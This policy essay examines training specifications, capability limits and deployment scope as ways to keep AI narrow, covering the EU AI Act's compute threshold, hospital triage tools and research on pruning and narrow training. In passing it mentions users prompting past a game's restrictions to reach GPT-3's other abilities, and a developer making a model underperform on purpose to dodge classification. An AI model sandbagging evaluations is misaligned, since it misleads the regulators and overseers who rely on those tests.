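# Keeping AI narrow: training specifications, capability limits and deployment scope as brakes on general-purpose AI

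## Three ways to keep an AI system narrow

A narrow AI system is competent in only one task or domain, such as playing chess or estimating which hospital patients will need intensive care. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. ChatGPT and most other well-known AI products of the 2020s run on general-purpose models, and a company that wants an AI tool for a single job now often adapts one. Some researchers and legislators want developers to build fewer general-purpose systems and more tools for particular tasks. They could fix in advance what a developer trains a model for, limit what the finished model can do, or limit what people may use it for. Each method applies at a different stage of making a product.

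### From raw text to product

Almost all prominent AI systems today are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) explains how developers find the weights. They define a score for how well the network does at some task, and a training program then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that improve the score. If the score rewards winning at Go, the result is a system that can only play Go.

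A language model starts the same way, with a stage called pretraining. Here the score rewards predicting the next piece of text, over a large fraction of all the good-quality text ever written. Many different abilities help with this, because the text includes proofs, computer code, recipes and medical case reports. A network is better at predicting the next word after "crushing chest pain spreading to the left arm, so the nurse called the" if it has learned something about heart attacks. It is better at predicting the next line of a program if it can, in effect, write programs. The trainers don't select these abilities individually. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it developed abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen. Some people have called language models narrow because predicting text sounds like one task, but Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of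 Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the label is misleading.

Pretraining also accounts for much of the cost. Aguirre put the computation behind the leading models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of data, such as good answers written by people or rewards for correct answers. Fine-tuning can also push a model towards one field, such as radiology. Finally, the developer or a customer builds a product by writing standing instructions that accompany every request, adding filters, and connecting tools such as web search or software that lets the model work through a job in many steps.

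The order of these stages explains why one model has so many uses. Once a developer has paid for pretraining, it can sell the same weights to a hospital, a law firm and a games studio, with different instructions for each. A developer that trains a model from scratch only for hospitals has to recover the whole cost from them.

### The model and the system around it

People use "model" and "system" loosely, but the difference matters for restrictions. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found the boundary between the two badly blurred. They propose that a model consists of the trained weights and the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses those weights. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.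 Similarly, under *Recital 97* of the European Union's AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In this sense, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why the distinction between a model and the system built around it matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but any personal data the weights had absorbed may well have stayed there.

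The Italian case illustrates a problem with using product rules to keep AI narrow. Restricting a system does not change the underlying model, and the same weights can run in another product without the restriction.

### Where each lever acts

A training specification sets out, before training begins, the data, objective, model size and computation that a developer will use. It takes effect earliest of the three methods. Only the organisation that trains the model can carry it out, and a regulator that wants one has to ask for it before training starts. A hospital choosing among finished models can pick one that was trained suitably, but it cannot change how that model was trained.

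A capability limit is a ceiling on what a finished model can do, whatever anyone uses it for. The developer can try to meet it by leaving certain material out of the training data, or by unlearning, which means changing the weights after training so that the model loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Anyone with the weights, including a company that has downloaded a freely available model, can also attempt unlearning, or try to train the lost abilities back in. Capability limits and training specifications overlap in practice, because both can involve leaving data out. But an inspector checks compliance with a training specification using records of what went into training, and compliance with a capability limit by testing what the model can do.

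Deployment scope defines who may use a system, for which tasks and under what conditions. It applies last of the three methods and involves the most parties. The model's developer can set contract terms, the firm that builds the product can write instructions and filters, a hospital that uses it can set a policy, and a regulator can approve it for one use only. When the underlying model is general-purpose, the result is a scoped system, which is offered for one use but keeps the model's other abilities.

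### A triage assistant, built three times

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to help with triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. A nurse enters what is known about the patient, and the assistant recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

The hospital could buy a model trained only for clinical work. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied one such tool in three American emergency departments. The tool uses only a patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. From these it estimates the probability of critical care (admission to intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If either of the first two probabilities passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to assign the patient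 to levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and may overrule it. Nobody could use the tool to write a phishing email, because it has no output that could contain one. After the tool was introduced, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. This was a before-and-after comparison, and adjusting for other changes reduces the 19-minute gain to about 16.

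Training only on clinical data can go much further than that. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which the health-records company Epic developed with Microsoft and Yale. The team used the architecture of Qwen2, a general language model, but started from random weights and trained only on 115 billion medical events from the records of 118 million patients. Given a patient's history, Comet generates many possible futures, event by event, and the share of those futures that include a stroke is the estimated risk of stroke. The team tested it on 78 tasks without training it separately for any of them. It generally matched or beat models built for a single task, though it fell short on outcomes for patients being treated for high cholesterol. By the team's figures, the largest Comet took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP to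 train, roughly 700 to 7,000 times less than Aguirre's range for general models. Comet has broad abilities within medicine and none outside it because of its training data, since its architecture is that of a general language model.

The hospital's supplier could instead cut down a general model by fine-tuning it on clinical material and then trying to remove capabilities a triage desk does not need, such as the ability to attack computer networks. Unlike the fixed-input tool, this version could read a nurse's free-text notes or a patient's own account in Portuguese. But the supplier would have to know which capabilities to remove, and then show that they were gone rather than dormant. Fine-tuning for a speciality is not enough to show this. GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI trained on protein data for work in the life sciences, reportedly began as a scaled-down version of the general model GPT-4o,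 and one cannot tell from its narrow purpose how much of GPT-4o's general capability remains.

The cheapest approach is to rent a full general model and give it a paragraph of instructions to answer triage questions and decline everything else. The model's weights are the same ones that serve every other customer. For example, OpenAI reports on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A triage assistant built on Astra would still have that ability behind its instructions and any other safeguards from OpenAI and the supplier. The nurses would have no reason to notice it, but someone who got past those safeguards could find it.

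At the desk, the three assistants could look identical, each with a form, a number and a sentence of explanation. Even the tool that Levin and colleagues studied gives its reasons in ordinary language. But an inspector has to check each of the three differently. To confirm that the clinical-only model is narrow, the inspector needs the training records, above all the data and the starting weights. For the cut-down model, the inspector has to test for the abilities that the supplier says it removed and try hard to bring them back. For the scoped system, the inspector has to try to break through the instructions and filters, look at logs of actual use, and repeat both checks whenever the developer changes the model.

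A system's design also affects how easy it is to check its accuracy. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, points out that language models answer in free text that varies from one reply to the next, which makes them hard to evaluate for use in medical devices. Models that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of triage categories may be easier to evaluate. Bontrup tested 16 such models and concluded that they should not replace existing triage software. The best of them chose the right category for 72.1% of 233 invented cases, and on 10,000 real cases their answers matched those of an established algorithm only 56.1% of the time.

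Free text also makes a tool harder to test. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports an experiment at UT Southwestern Medical Center with real emergency records. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail. Across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail was enough to push some high-risk patients down the queue. A fixed-input tool can have the same problem, because the list of active medical problems can include a stigmatised diagnosis. But a tester can vary that one field and watch the result, whereas no tester can try every detail that might appear in free text.

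Keeping a system narrow also doesn't make it ready for patients. Narrowness affects what else the system can do, but the hospital still has to find out whether it does its own job well. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of AI-assisted triage in adult emergency departments. The models scored 0.874 at distinguishing patients who would deteriorate from those who would not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ashour and El-Banna still judged them unready for routine use, partly because so few studies had tested a model on patients from elsewhere.

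### Why some people want fewer general systems, and how far those systems lead

Advocates of narrow AI worry about what else a general-purpose model might do. Aguirre notes that a chess program may play a move no human foresaw, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. With a general-purpose model, the range of possible actions is itself hard to predict. His campaign site, Keep the Future Human, argues that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until we can guarantee that they are secure. Keeping systems narrow removes the generality. The harms Aguirre has in mind include new weapons, the replacement of most human workers, the concentration of power in a few companies and, at worst, AI that people can no longer control. In endorsing the essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell adds that we can have the enormous benefits people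 expect from artificial general intelligence without creating it. Aguirre would pursue those benefits with what he calls Tool AI, built to assist people and not to act as an autonomous general agent, and would back this with legal limits on computation and stricter liability. Even someone who rejects the gloomier forecasts can question why a system used for triage should also be an expert at breaking into computers.

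But at the end of 2026, general models are very good, and in many fields better than specialised ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 language models on medical cases and found that the general-purpose ones consistently beat the specialised medical ones. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning usually improved on the original model, though a newer general model narrowly beat one of the medical models on one of the two sets of tests. Both studies compared general language models with medical language models, many of which are general models with further training, so we can learn little from them about a model like Comet. General models now also compete in protein design, which until recently was done by purpose-built models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported proteins that showed evidence of binding for each of the company's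 five chosen targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, compared with 19% in the original paper on the specialised model RFdiffusion, and that specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. In a purely computational test, however, OpenAI's newest internal model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. A hospital may want to use both kinds of model, since *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that general and specialist models working together did significantly better on three clinical decision tasks than either kind alone.

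## Where the line between narrow and general-purpose AI is drawn

A rule that favours narrow AI needs a test for narrowness, and lawmakers have struggled to write one. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems into risk classes by use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that general-purpose AI is hard to place in these classes because it has no single use. In December 2022 the EU's member states agreed a draft definition of general-purpose systems. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought the definition so loose that it might cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% could not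 tell.

Five products make good test cases for any definition:

- A protein-structure predictor, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, takes the chemical sequence of a protein and predicts its three-dimensional shape.
- A DNA language model learns to predict missing letters in genetic sequences. Biologists can then use it for other jobs, such as estimating whether a mutation is harmful.
- A driving model turns camera images into steering and braking.
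- A code-only language model has learned from computer programs and writes nothing else.
- The triage assistant is the cheapest version from the previous section, a general model with a paragraph of instructions.

### The EU definition and the compute criterion

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Others must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition applies however the provider sells the model, but excludes models still in research or prototyping. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

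The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, supply one. The Commission decided that it could not list every ability a general model must have, so it chose two properties that developers can check easily. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as speech or text, including computer code), images from text, or video from text. The Commission singled out language on the grounds that a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

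The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), published that summer by the law firm Mayer Brown, still gives the threshold as 10²³. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be above it.

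A developer can apply both parts of the criterion before training starts. It knows what kind of output the model will produce, and for most large language models it can estimate the computation with a short formula:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, chiefly its weights) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Alternatively, the developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they reach. Outsiders can make the same calculations if the developer publishes the figures. The Commission calculated the totals for eight existing models this way.

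Meeting or missing the criterion does not settle the question, however. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" cannot do a wide range of tasks, and a model that falls short of it is general-purpose if it can. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech and was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. This model meets the criterion because it produces text and used ten times the threshold, but it is still narrow. Disputed cases therefore depend on what counts as a wide range of tasks, which the guidelines do not quantify.

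### Why computation is a poor measure of breadth

The formula multiplies the size of a model by the amount of training data, regardless of how varied the data is. Training the Commission's hypothetical transcription model could take 10²⁴ FLOP on recorded speech alone, and training a weather model could take as much on atmospheric measurements.

A model can also cross the threshold by training repeatedly on the same text. One of the eight models that the Commission examined is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on 61 billion tokens of text 164 times. This took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the threshold, while a single pass would have taken less than 10²¹ FLOP. The repeated passes may well have improved the model, but they did not introduce any new subjects.

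A fairly general model can also fall below the threshold. Another of the eight is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, three quarters of the threshold. Under Recital 98 of the AI Act, however, models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the training data, such as the next word, without human labels. This model is therefore general under the recital but presumed not to be under the guidelines. A third model has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

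The Commission's working paper had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10²³ because the models in its sample that used less than that came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. That may be a sensible reason to exempt those developers, but it is unrelated to what their models can do.

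The Commission itself calls training computation an imperfect proxy and says it may turn to benchmarks later. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that regulators favor computation and model size because these are easy to define and measure, but that the harms depend on the application, so they would regulate uses instead.

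The threshold is also easy to get around. For the 10²³ test, a developer counts only the computation that directly updates the model's own weights. It can therefore train a large general model, then train a smaller one to imitate it (distillation), without counting the computation used to train the larger model. Estimates also only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²³. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fit under any fixed threshold.

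Missing a small general model may not matter much under the AI Act, because the aim is to get information from providers whose models many others build on. It would matter more under a law that rewarded narrowness, because a general chatbot trained with 9 × 10²² FLOP would qualify for the reward if the law treated everything below the threshold as narrow.

### Tasks outside the training

In 2022 Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and four co-authors proposed defining a general-purpose AI system as one that can do, or be adapted to do, several different tasks, including some it was "not intentionally and specifically trained" to do. Their short article on the proposal, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, distinguishes such systems from products that bundle several narrow ones. A phone app that combines a translator, a chess program and a speech recogniser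 can do three things, but each part does only what its makers trained it to do.

Applying this definition means comparing what the developer intended the model to do with what the finished model can do. This requires testing the finished model, so nobody can complete the comparison before training ends. It also requires the developer's records, so an outsider cannot complete it without the developer's help. A developer that wanted its model to count as narrow could easily declare a long list of intended tasks and add a few examples of each to the fine-tuning data. Fewer of the model's abilities would then count as unplanned, though the model would be no narrower.

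The line also depends on what counts as a distinct task. The medical model Comet handled 78 prediction tasks without separate training for any of them. If predicting two different diseases counts as two tasks, Comet is general-purpose, even though it can do nothing outside medicine. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, raises the same question. Gutierrez and his co-authors classify it as general-purpose, as does Aguirre's table of AI types in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. The Commission's guidelines would classify a model that can only play chess or video games as narrow, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

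Wang and colleagues draw the line by training method, which an inspector could check in a training plan. In their account, developers almost always train task-specific systems on examples paired with correct answers, such as photographs of components labelled "faulty" or "sound". They train general-purpose models by self-supervision, with no particular task beyond it. A general model later fine-tuned for a single prediction task stays general because it still relies on the broad internal representation it started with. This test classifies the triage assistant clearly, but it works less well for a DNA language model, which also learns by self-supervision, though only from genetic sequences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some self-supervised systems are built for specific tasks, so training method alone cannot determine whether a system is general-purpose.

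### Four ways to measure generality

Uuk and colleagues consider how a regulator might measure distinct tasks. They compare four approaches, which they call quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

The quantity approach counts the tasks a system can do. One proposal, from Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, would class a system as general-purpose if people could reasonably foresee it doing, say, ten or more tasks from an official EU list without substantial modification. No such list exists, and the candidates differ greatly in length. BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, while the American occupational database O\*NET has about 19,500. O\*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, so a system could reach ten quite easily. Whoever writes the list has a good deal of control over which systems count as general-purpose,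 and a developer who knows the list can avoid the label by limiting a system to nine of its tasks.

A count of the tasks a model can do also has to consider how well it does them. A basic autocomplete program can in principle finish a complex report, but badly. Under the performance approach, testers would run a finished model on benchmarks and count only the tasks it does well enough. Regulators would have to agree on a pass mark for each task, and a developer could game the test by making its model do poorly on purpose.

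Adaptability is how easily people can get a system to do something new, whether with instructions, a few examples or fine-tuning. A face-recognition system is not very adaptable, since it is useless without a picture. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was highly adaptable. It was designed only as a game, but players found prompts that gave them access to the rest of GPT-3's abilities. Of the four approaches, this one is the most useful for scoped systems because a tester can apply it to the finished product as well as to the model. However, the result depends on how much access the tester has. If a supplier replaces the text box with a form and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, the model will look less adaptable to outsiders, even though someone with the weights could still adapt it as before.

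Emergent abilities are those that appear only when developers make a model larger or train it for longer. A model with 100 billion parameters may perform tasks that a one-billion-parameter version of the same design cannot. By late 2022 researchers had found more than 100 examples in language models. Uuk and colleagues regard emergence as good evidence of generality when it has been observed, but its apparent absence proves little, because users can discover an ability long after release and developers can avoid finding one by testing less.

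Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four, but they also advise regulators to consider the four together. The any-one rule makes evasion harder because a developer would have to stay below every threshold. It also raises the risk of misclassifying narrow systems as general-purpose, which Uuk and colleagues want to avoid.

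### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre worries most about AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. His *Keep the Future Human* defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a framework for describing progress towards human-level AI, similarly rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it covers. It treats autonomy as a matter of how people deploy the system.

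Aguirre's separation of generality, intelligence and autonomy helps with a system like AlphaFold, which is extremely good at one thing. But he describes his categories as points on continuous scales and gives no cut-off for generality. Testers could assess generality and intelligence once a model exists. Autonomy depends on the product, so they would have to check what the product can do without a person's approval, and check again whenever the supplier changes it.

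The concern is with systems that combine all three properties, so a developer can avoid it by building a system that scores low on just one. Autonomy is probably the easiest to reduce, at least on paper. A supplier can add a button for a person to approve each action, but a busy customer can click it every time without reading.

Aguirre's definition of Tool AI also allows for general-purpose AI at about average human level, combined with narrow AI and guaranteed control, so not every acceptable system has to be narrow. A law based on his three dimensions would limit a combination of properties, which is less restrictive than requiring systems to be built for one domain.

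### The same five cases under each test

The people who devised these tests discuss only some of the five cases, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from the wording. The last column gives autonomy, generality and intelligence, in that order. "Intelligence" here means competence at the system's own job.

| Case | EU compute criterion | Tasks outside the training | The four approaches | Three dimensions |
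|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow: it outputs shapes | Narrow, if it only predicts structures | Narrow, unless it is easy to adapt to new tasks | Low, low, high |
| DNA language model | Probably narrow: genetic sequences are not language in the usual sense | General, if jobs within genetics count as distinct tasks | Depends on the task list | Low, fairly low, high |
| Driving model | Narrow: it outputs steering and braking | Narrow, if driving is one task | Narrow on most task lists | High, low, high |
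| Code-only language model | General above 10²³ FLOP, because text includes code | General: it can write kinds of program nobody trained it for | General on adaptability, at least | Depends on the product, medium, high |
| General model sold for triage | The model is general; the product needs a separate judgement | General | General on adaptability | Low as sold, high, high |

The tests give the most consistent results for the protein-structure predictor and the driving model, but even these results depend on how the model is designed. If a carmaker built its driving model on a large language model so that it could explain its decisions to passengers, the model would produce language and could exceed 10²³ FLOP of training compute, in which case the Commission would presume it to be general-purpose.

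The definitions differ most on the DNA model. The EU criterion probably excludes it however much computation it used, while a literal reading of Gutierrez's definition includes it. Which answer is better depends on the purpose of the rule. A model that knows only genetics should satisfy someone who wants AI confined to single domains, but not someone worried about engineered viruses. Aguirre himself suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

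The code-only model is useful well beyond software companies, because people use programs to run banks, laboratories and power stations. Yet it might be classed as narrow under a rule about training data, since its data come from one domain. The Commission's decision to count code as text therefore looks right.

A regulator's options under any of these judgements depend on when the judgement can be made. Before training, an inspector can check the planned computation, type of output and training method. The inspector can assess competence across many tasks only afterwards, when the developer has already spent the money and the model exists.

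The triage assistant's classification depends on whether the inspector examines the model or the product. Article 3(66) of the AI Act separately defines a general-purpose AI system. Gstrein and colleagues explain that such a system is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. If a nurse can get the assistant to write a poem or a computer program, it is hard to argue that it serves only one purpose. If the supplier has blocked everything except triage, the product may not count as a general-purpose system, but the model inside it is still general-purpose and the model's developer keeps the duties that apply to such models.

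Fine-tuning a model will rarely transfer those duties to the supplier. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 200 times the computation used to train the largest Comet from scratch.

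## Training specifications: building a model for one domain

A training specification describes what goes into a model, so a regulator can use one without first defining what counts as a wide range of tasks. But nobody can predict a model's abilities with certainty from what went into it. A model that meets its specification may turn out to be broader than anyone expected, or it may perform its intended task poorly.

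### What the developer would commit to

The data matter most because they make the medical model Comet narrow. A specification should therefore list kinds of content as well as sources. A source listed as "hospital records" could include millions of doctors' free-text notes, and a model that learns to predict those notes learns to write English.

A training specification should state the objective, which is the score that training improves, and list the model's possible outputs. A model that predicts the next medical code and has only codes in its vocabulary cannot produce a sentence.

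Architecture and size do less to keep a model narrow, but an inspector can use them, along with the amount of data, to estimate how much computation the training needs. A developer that asks for a hundred times that amount is probably planning to train on something else. Computation is therefore useful for checking whether a stated plan is complete, though it is a poor measure of a model's breadth.

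The developer should also declare the starting weights, because a general model fine-tuned on hospital records remains largely general. Any "teacher" model that the new one will imitate through distillation should be declared too. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully declare random starting weights and then train on millions of pages written by a general model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights their developers keep private.

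Finally, the specification has to cover training after release. A hospital will want to update its model as treatments and patients change, and without a limit on later training, those updates could broaden a narrow model.

### A sample for the triage assistant

Most of the figures for a sample specification come from ETHOS, an existing research model. Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation*. They trained it on the records of almost 300,000 patients at one Boston hospital, leaving out clinical notes. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of tokens, using one to seven tokens for each event. A blood-test result, for instance, becomes a code for the test followed by one of ten bands from low to high. Like Comet, ETHOS estimates risks by generating possible futures for a patient, at least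 100 each time.

A specification for a similar triage model might look like this:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate an emergency patient's risk of hospital admission, and of intensive care or death within 12 hours |
| Data | Coded records of about 270,000 patients (320 million tokens): age, sex, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures, medicines, test results and times. No clinical notes, web text, computer code or output from another model |
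| Objective | Predict the next token in a patient's record |
| Outputs | Medical codes, result bands and time intervals only |
| Starting point | Random weights, with no teacher model |
| Architecture | Transformer (the usual design for language models) with at most 50 million parameters |
| Computation | At most 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Later training | Newer records of the same kind, within the same computation limit each year. Any new type of data or output needs a new specification |

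This is an illustration, not an official form, and the limits on size and computation do not come from ETHOS, though they are consistent with each other. Training a 50-million-parameter model for ten passes through 320 million tokens takes 6 × 50 million × 3.2 billion, or about 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is just under the ceiling and about 100,000 times below the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. A later section covers how an inspector could check that the developer kept to the plan.

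### Two domains where narrow training worked

In the sample, ETHOS predicted patient outcomes at triage better than the five-level urgency score that American emergency departments commonly use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ETHOS scored 0.912 at predicting which patients the hospital would admit, compared with 0.712 for the urgency score. For death or intensive care within 12 hours, ETHOS scored 0.937, compared with 0.807. The best of several simpler machine-learning models scored 0.846 and 0.888 on the two tasks. Some of ETHOS's advantage may come from using a patient's whole recorded history, which a triage nurse has little time to read. All the test patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data, and Renc and colleagues caution that the model may need retraining to work elsewhere.

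Geometry offers a more direct comparison between narrow and broader training. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A language model suggests points to add to a diagram, and a separate program applies fixed rules to look for a proof. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the full system solved 42 of 50 problems set between 2000 and 2024. The team trained one language model with 3.3 billion parameters from scratch on geometry alone. They fine-tuned a second model of the same size, already trained on public mathematics data, on the same geometry. The second model had a head start, but the two converged during training and performed about equally well on the Olympiad problems.

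So broader training is not always necessary, even for hard problems. But geometry is an unusually convenient domain. The team used around 300 million training theorems that a program had generated from random diagrams. The rule-based program could solve 16 of the 50 problems without a language model. A hospital cannot generate patient cases in the same way, and it has no program that can prove a triage decision correct.

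### Skills that depend on other skills

Some tasks may also be ones that a network can perform but cannot practically learn from examples of that task alone. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark built an artificial task to show how this can happen (*On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025).

The task is about parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. An example input is two switches, A and B, followed by six random binary digits, 1 0 1 1 0 1.

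- With only A on, the answer depends on the first, third and fourth digits. These are 1, 1 and 1, which makes three ones, so the answer is "odd".
- With only B on, it depends on the second, fifth and sixth digits. These are 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is again "odd".
- With both on, it depends on all six digits. There are four ones, so the answer is "even".

The network is given only the inputs and the correct answers, so it has to learn which digits each switch selects. Once it can do A and B separately, the combined task is easy, because whether the total is odd or even depends only on whether each of the two counts is odd or even. A network trained only on the combined task has to find all six digits together, because the digits are random and a network that has found five of them still does no better than guessing.

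The real experiment used four switches and 64 digits. Each switch selected four digits, so the combined task depended on 16. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and his co-authors trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined task, most of them within the first 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the combined task alone, and none learned it in the same number of examples. These networks had at least as many examples of the combined task as the others, so having too few examples of it does not explain the failure.

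The successful networks probably succeeded by calculating the four simple parities in their first layer of neurons and combining them in the second. Networks with only one such layer learned the combined task less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly. Giving the single layer more neurons, to match the two-layer networks in total size, did not help (16 of 40 succeeded). But even single-layer networks learned faster from the mixture than from the combined task alone, so building on earlier layers cannot be the only reason the simple tasks help.

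If the data clause of a specification lists only examples of the final task, it may exclude the easier material that makes the task learnable. The experiment suggests including simpler medical predictions, as ETHOS and Comet already do by learning to predict whole patient histories. It does not show that a triage model needs unrelated data, because the "broad" training data contained only the target task and its four components. But developers often don't know which simpler skills a task depends on, and a general dataset is likely to contain many of them without anyone having to choose. If the assistant must understand patients' own words, those skills include ordinary language, which is hard to learn without training on text about many subjects.

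The three researchers stress that the task is also fairly contrived. Parity is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn, and the researchers do not know whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They point out that in many fields developers can train specialised models on data from a single domain. Self-driving cars, for example, do not in their view need the broad text that language models train on.

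### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer that cannot train a good narrow model from scratch might prune a general one, which means removing the parts that the narrow task does not need. In the simplest version, the developer switches off each neuron in turn, measures how much worse the network gets at that task, and deletes the neurons that make the least difference.

Michaud and colleagues first tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated groups of parity tasks. They wanted to keep one group's combined task and remove the other's, but some neurons mattered to both. After they had pruned as hard as they could, a little extra training restored the skill they wanted to keep, but often brought back part of the unwanted one too. How much of it returned varied a great deal between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

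They had more success when they trained each network further before pruning it, on the wanted task alone and with a penalty on its weights. The training minimised:

error on the wanted task + λ × (sum over all neurons of the size of each neuron's weights)

The "size" is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. A neuron's penalty is zero only if all its weights are zero, so the training zeroes out whole neurons that contribute little to the wanted task. After this training, the researchers could prune more, and further training no longer restored the unwanted skill.

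They then compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch as ways of making small models for more natural tasks. One task was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. The general network they started from could recognise all ten digits and had two layers of 1,200 neurons. Pruning it produced smaller networks, from less data, than the other two methods did. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

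The second task was predicting text in Python code files. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, and trained what remained on Python files. They compared the results with models trained from scratch on Python, and with models that also learned from a larger Llama. For a given size and accuracy, the pruned models needed much less data. Surprisingly, after enough retraining, a model that had lost random parts did about as well as one that had lost the parts judged least useful for Python. The general model does not seem to have a distinct set of Python neurons that a developer could extract.

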